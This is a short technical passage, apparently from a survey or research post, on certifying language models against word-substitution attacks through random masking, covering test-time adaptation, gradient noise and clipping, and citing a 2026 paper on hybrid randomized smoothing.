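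An optimiser that works only on the masked text is again post-processing, so a language model could adapt its weights or its prompt to each masked copy and keep this certificate. But it would have to adapt to a text with nine in ten words missing, which may leave too little of a short question. Adding noise to the gradients is harder, because replacing a word is not a change that can be made arbitrarily small, so $L$ has no direct equivalent. Clipping each word's gradient separately fails, as it does with batch normalisation, because replacing one word also changes the other words' gradients. Clipping the gradient of the whole text would work, though the certificate would have to allow for the same fixed amount of change however many words were replaced, and the final prediction would still need its own masking.

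*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses attacks that combine different kinds of change. It is unclear whether anyone has certified a text-only language model that adapts to each input at test time.
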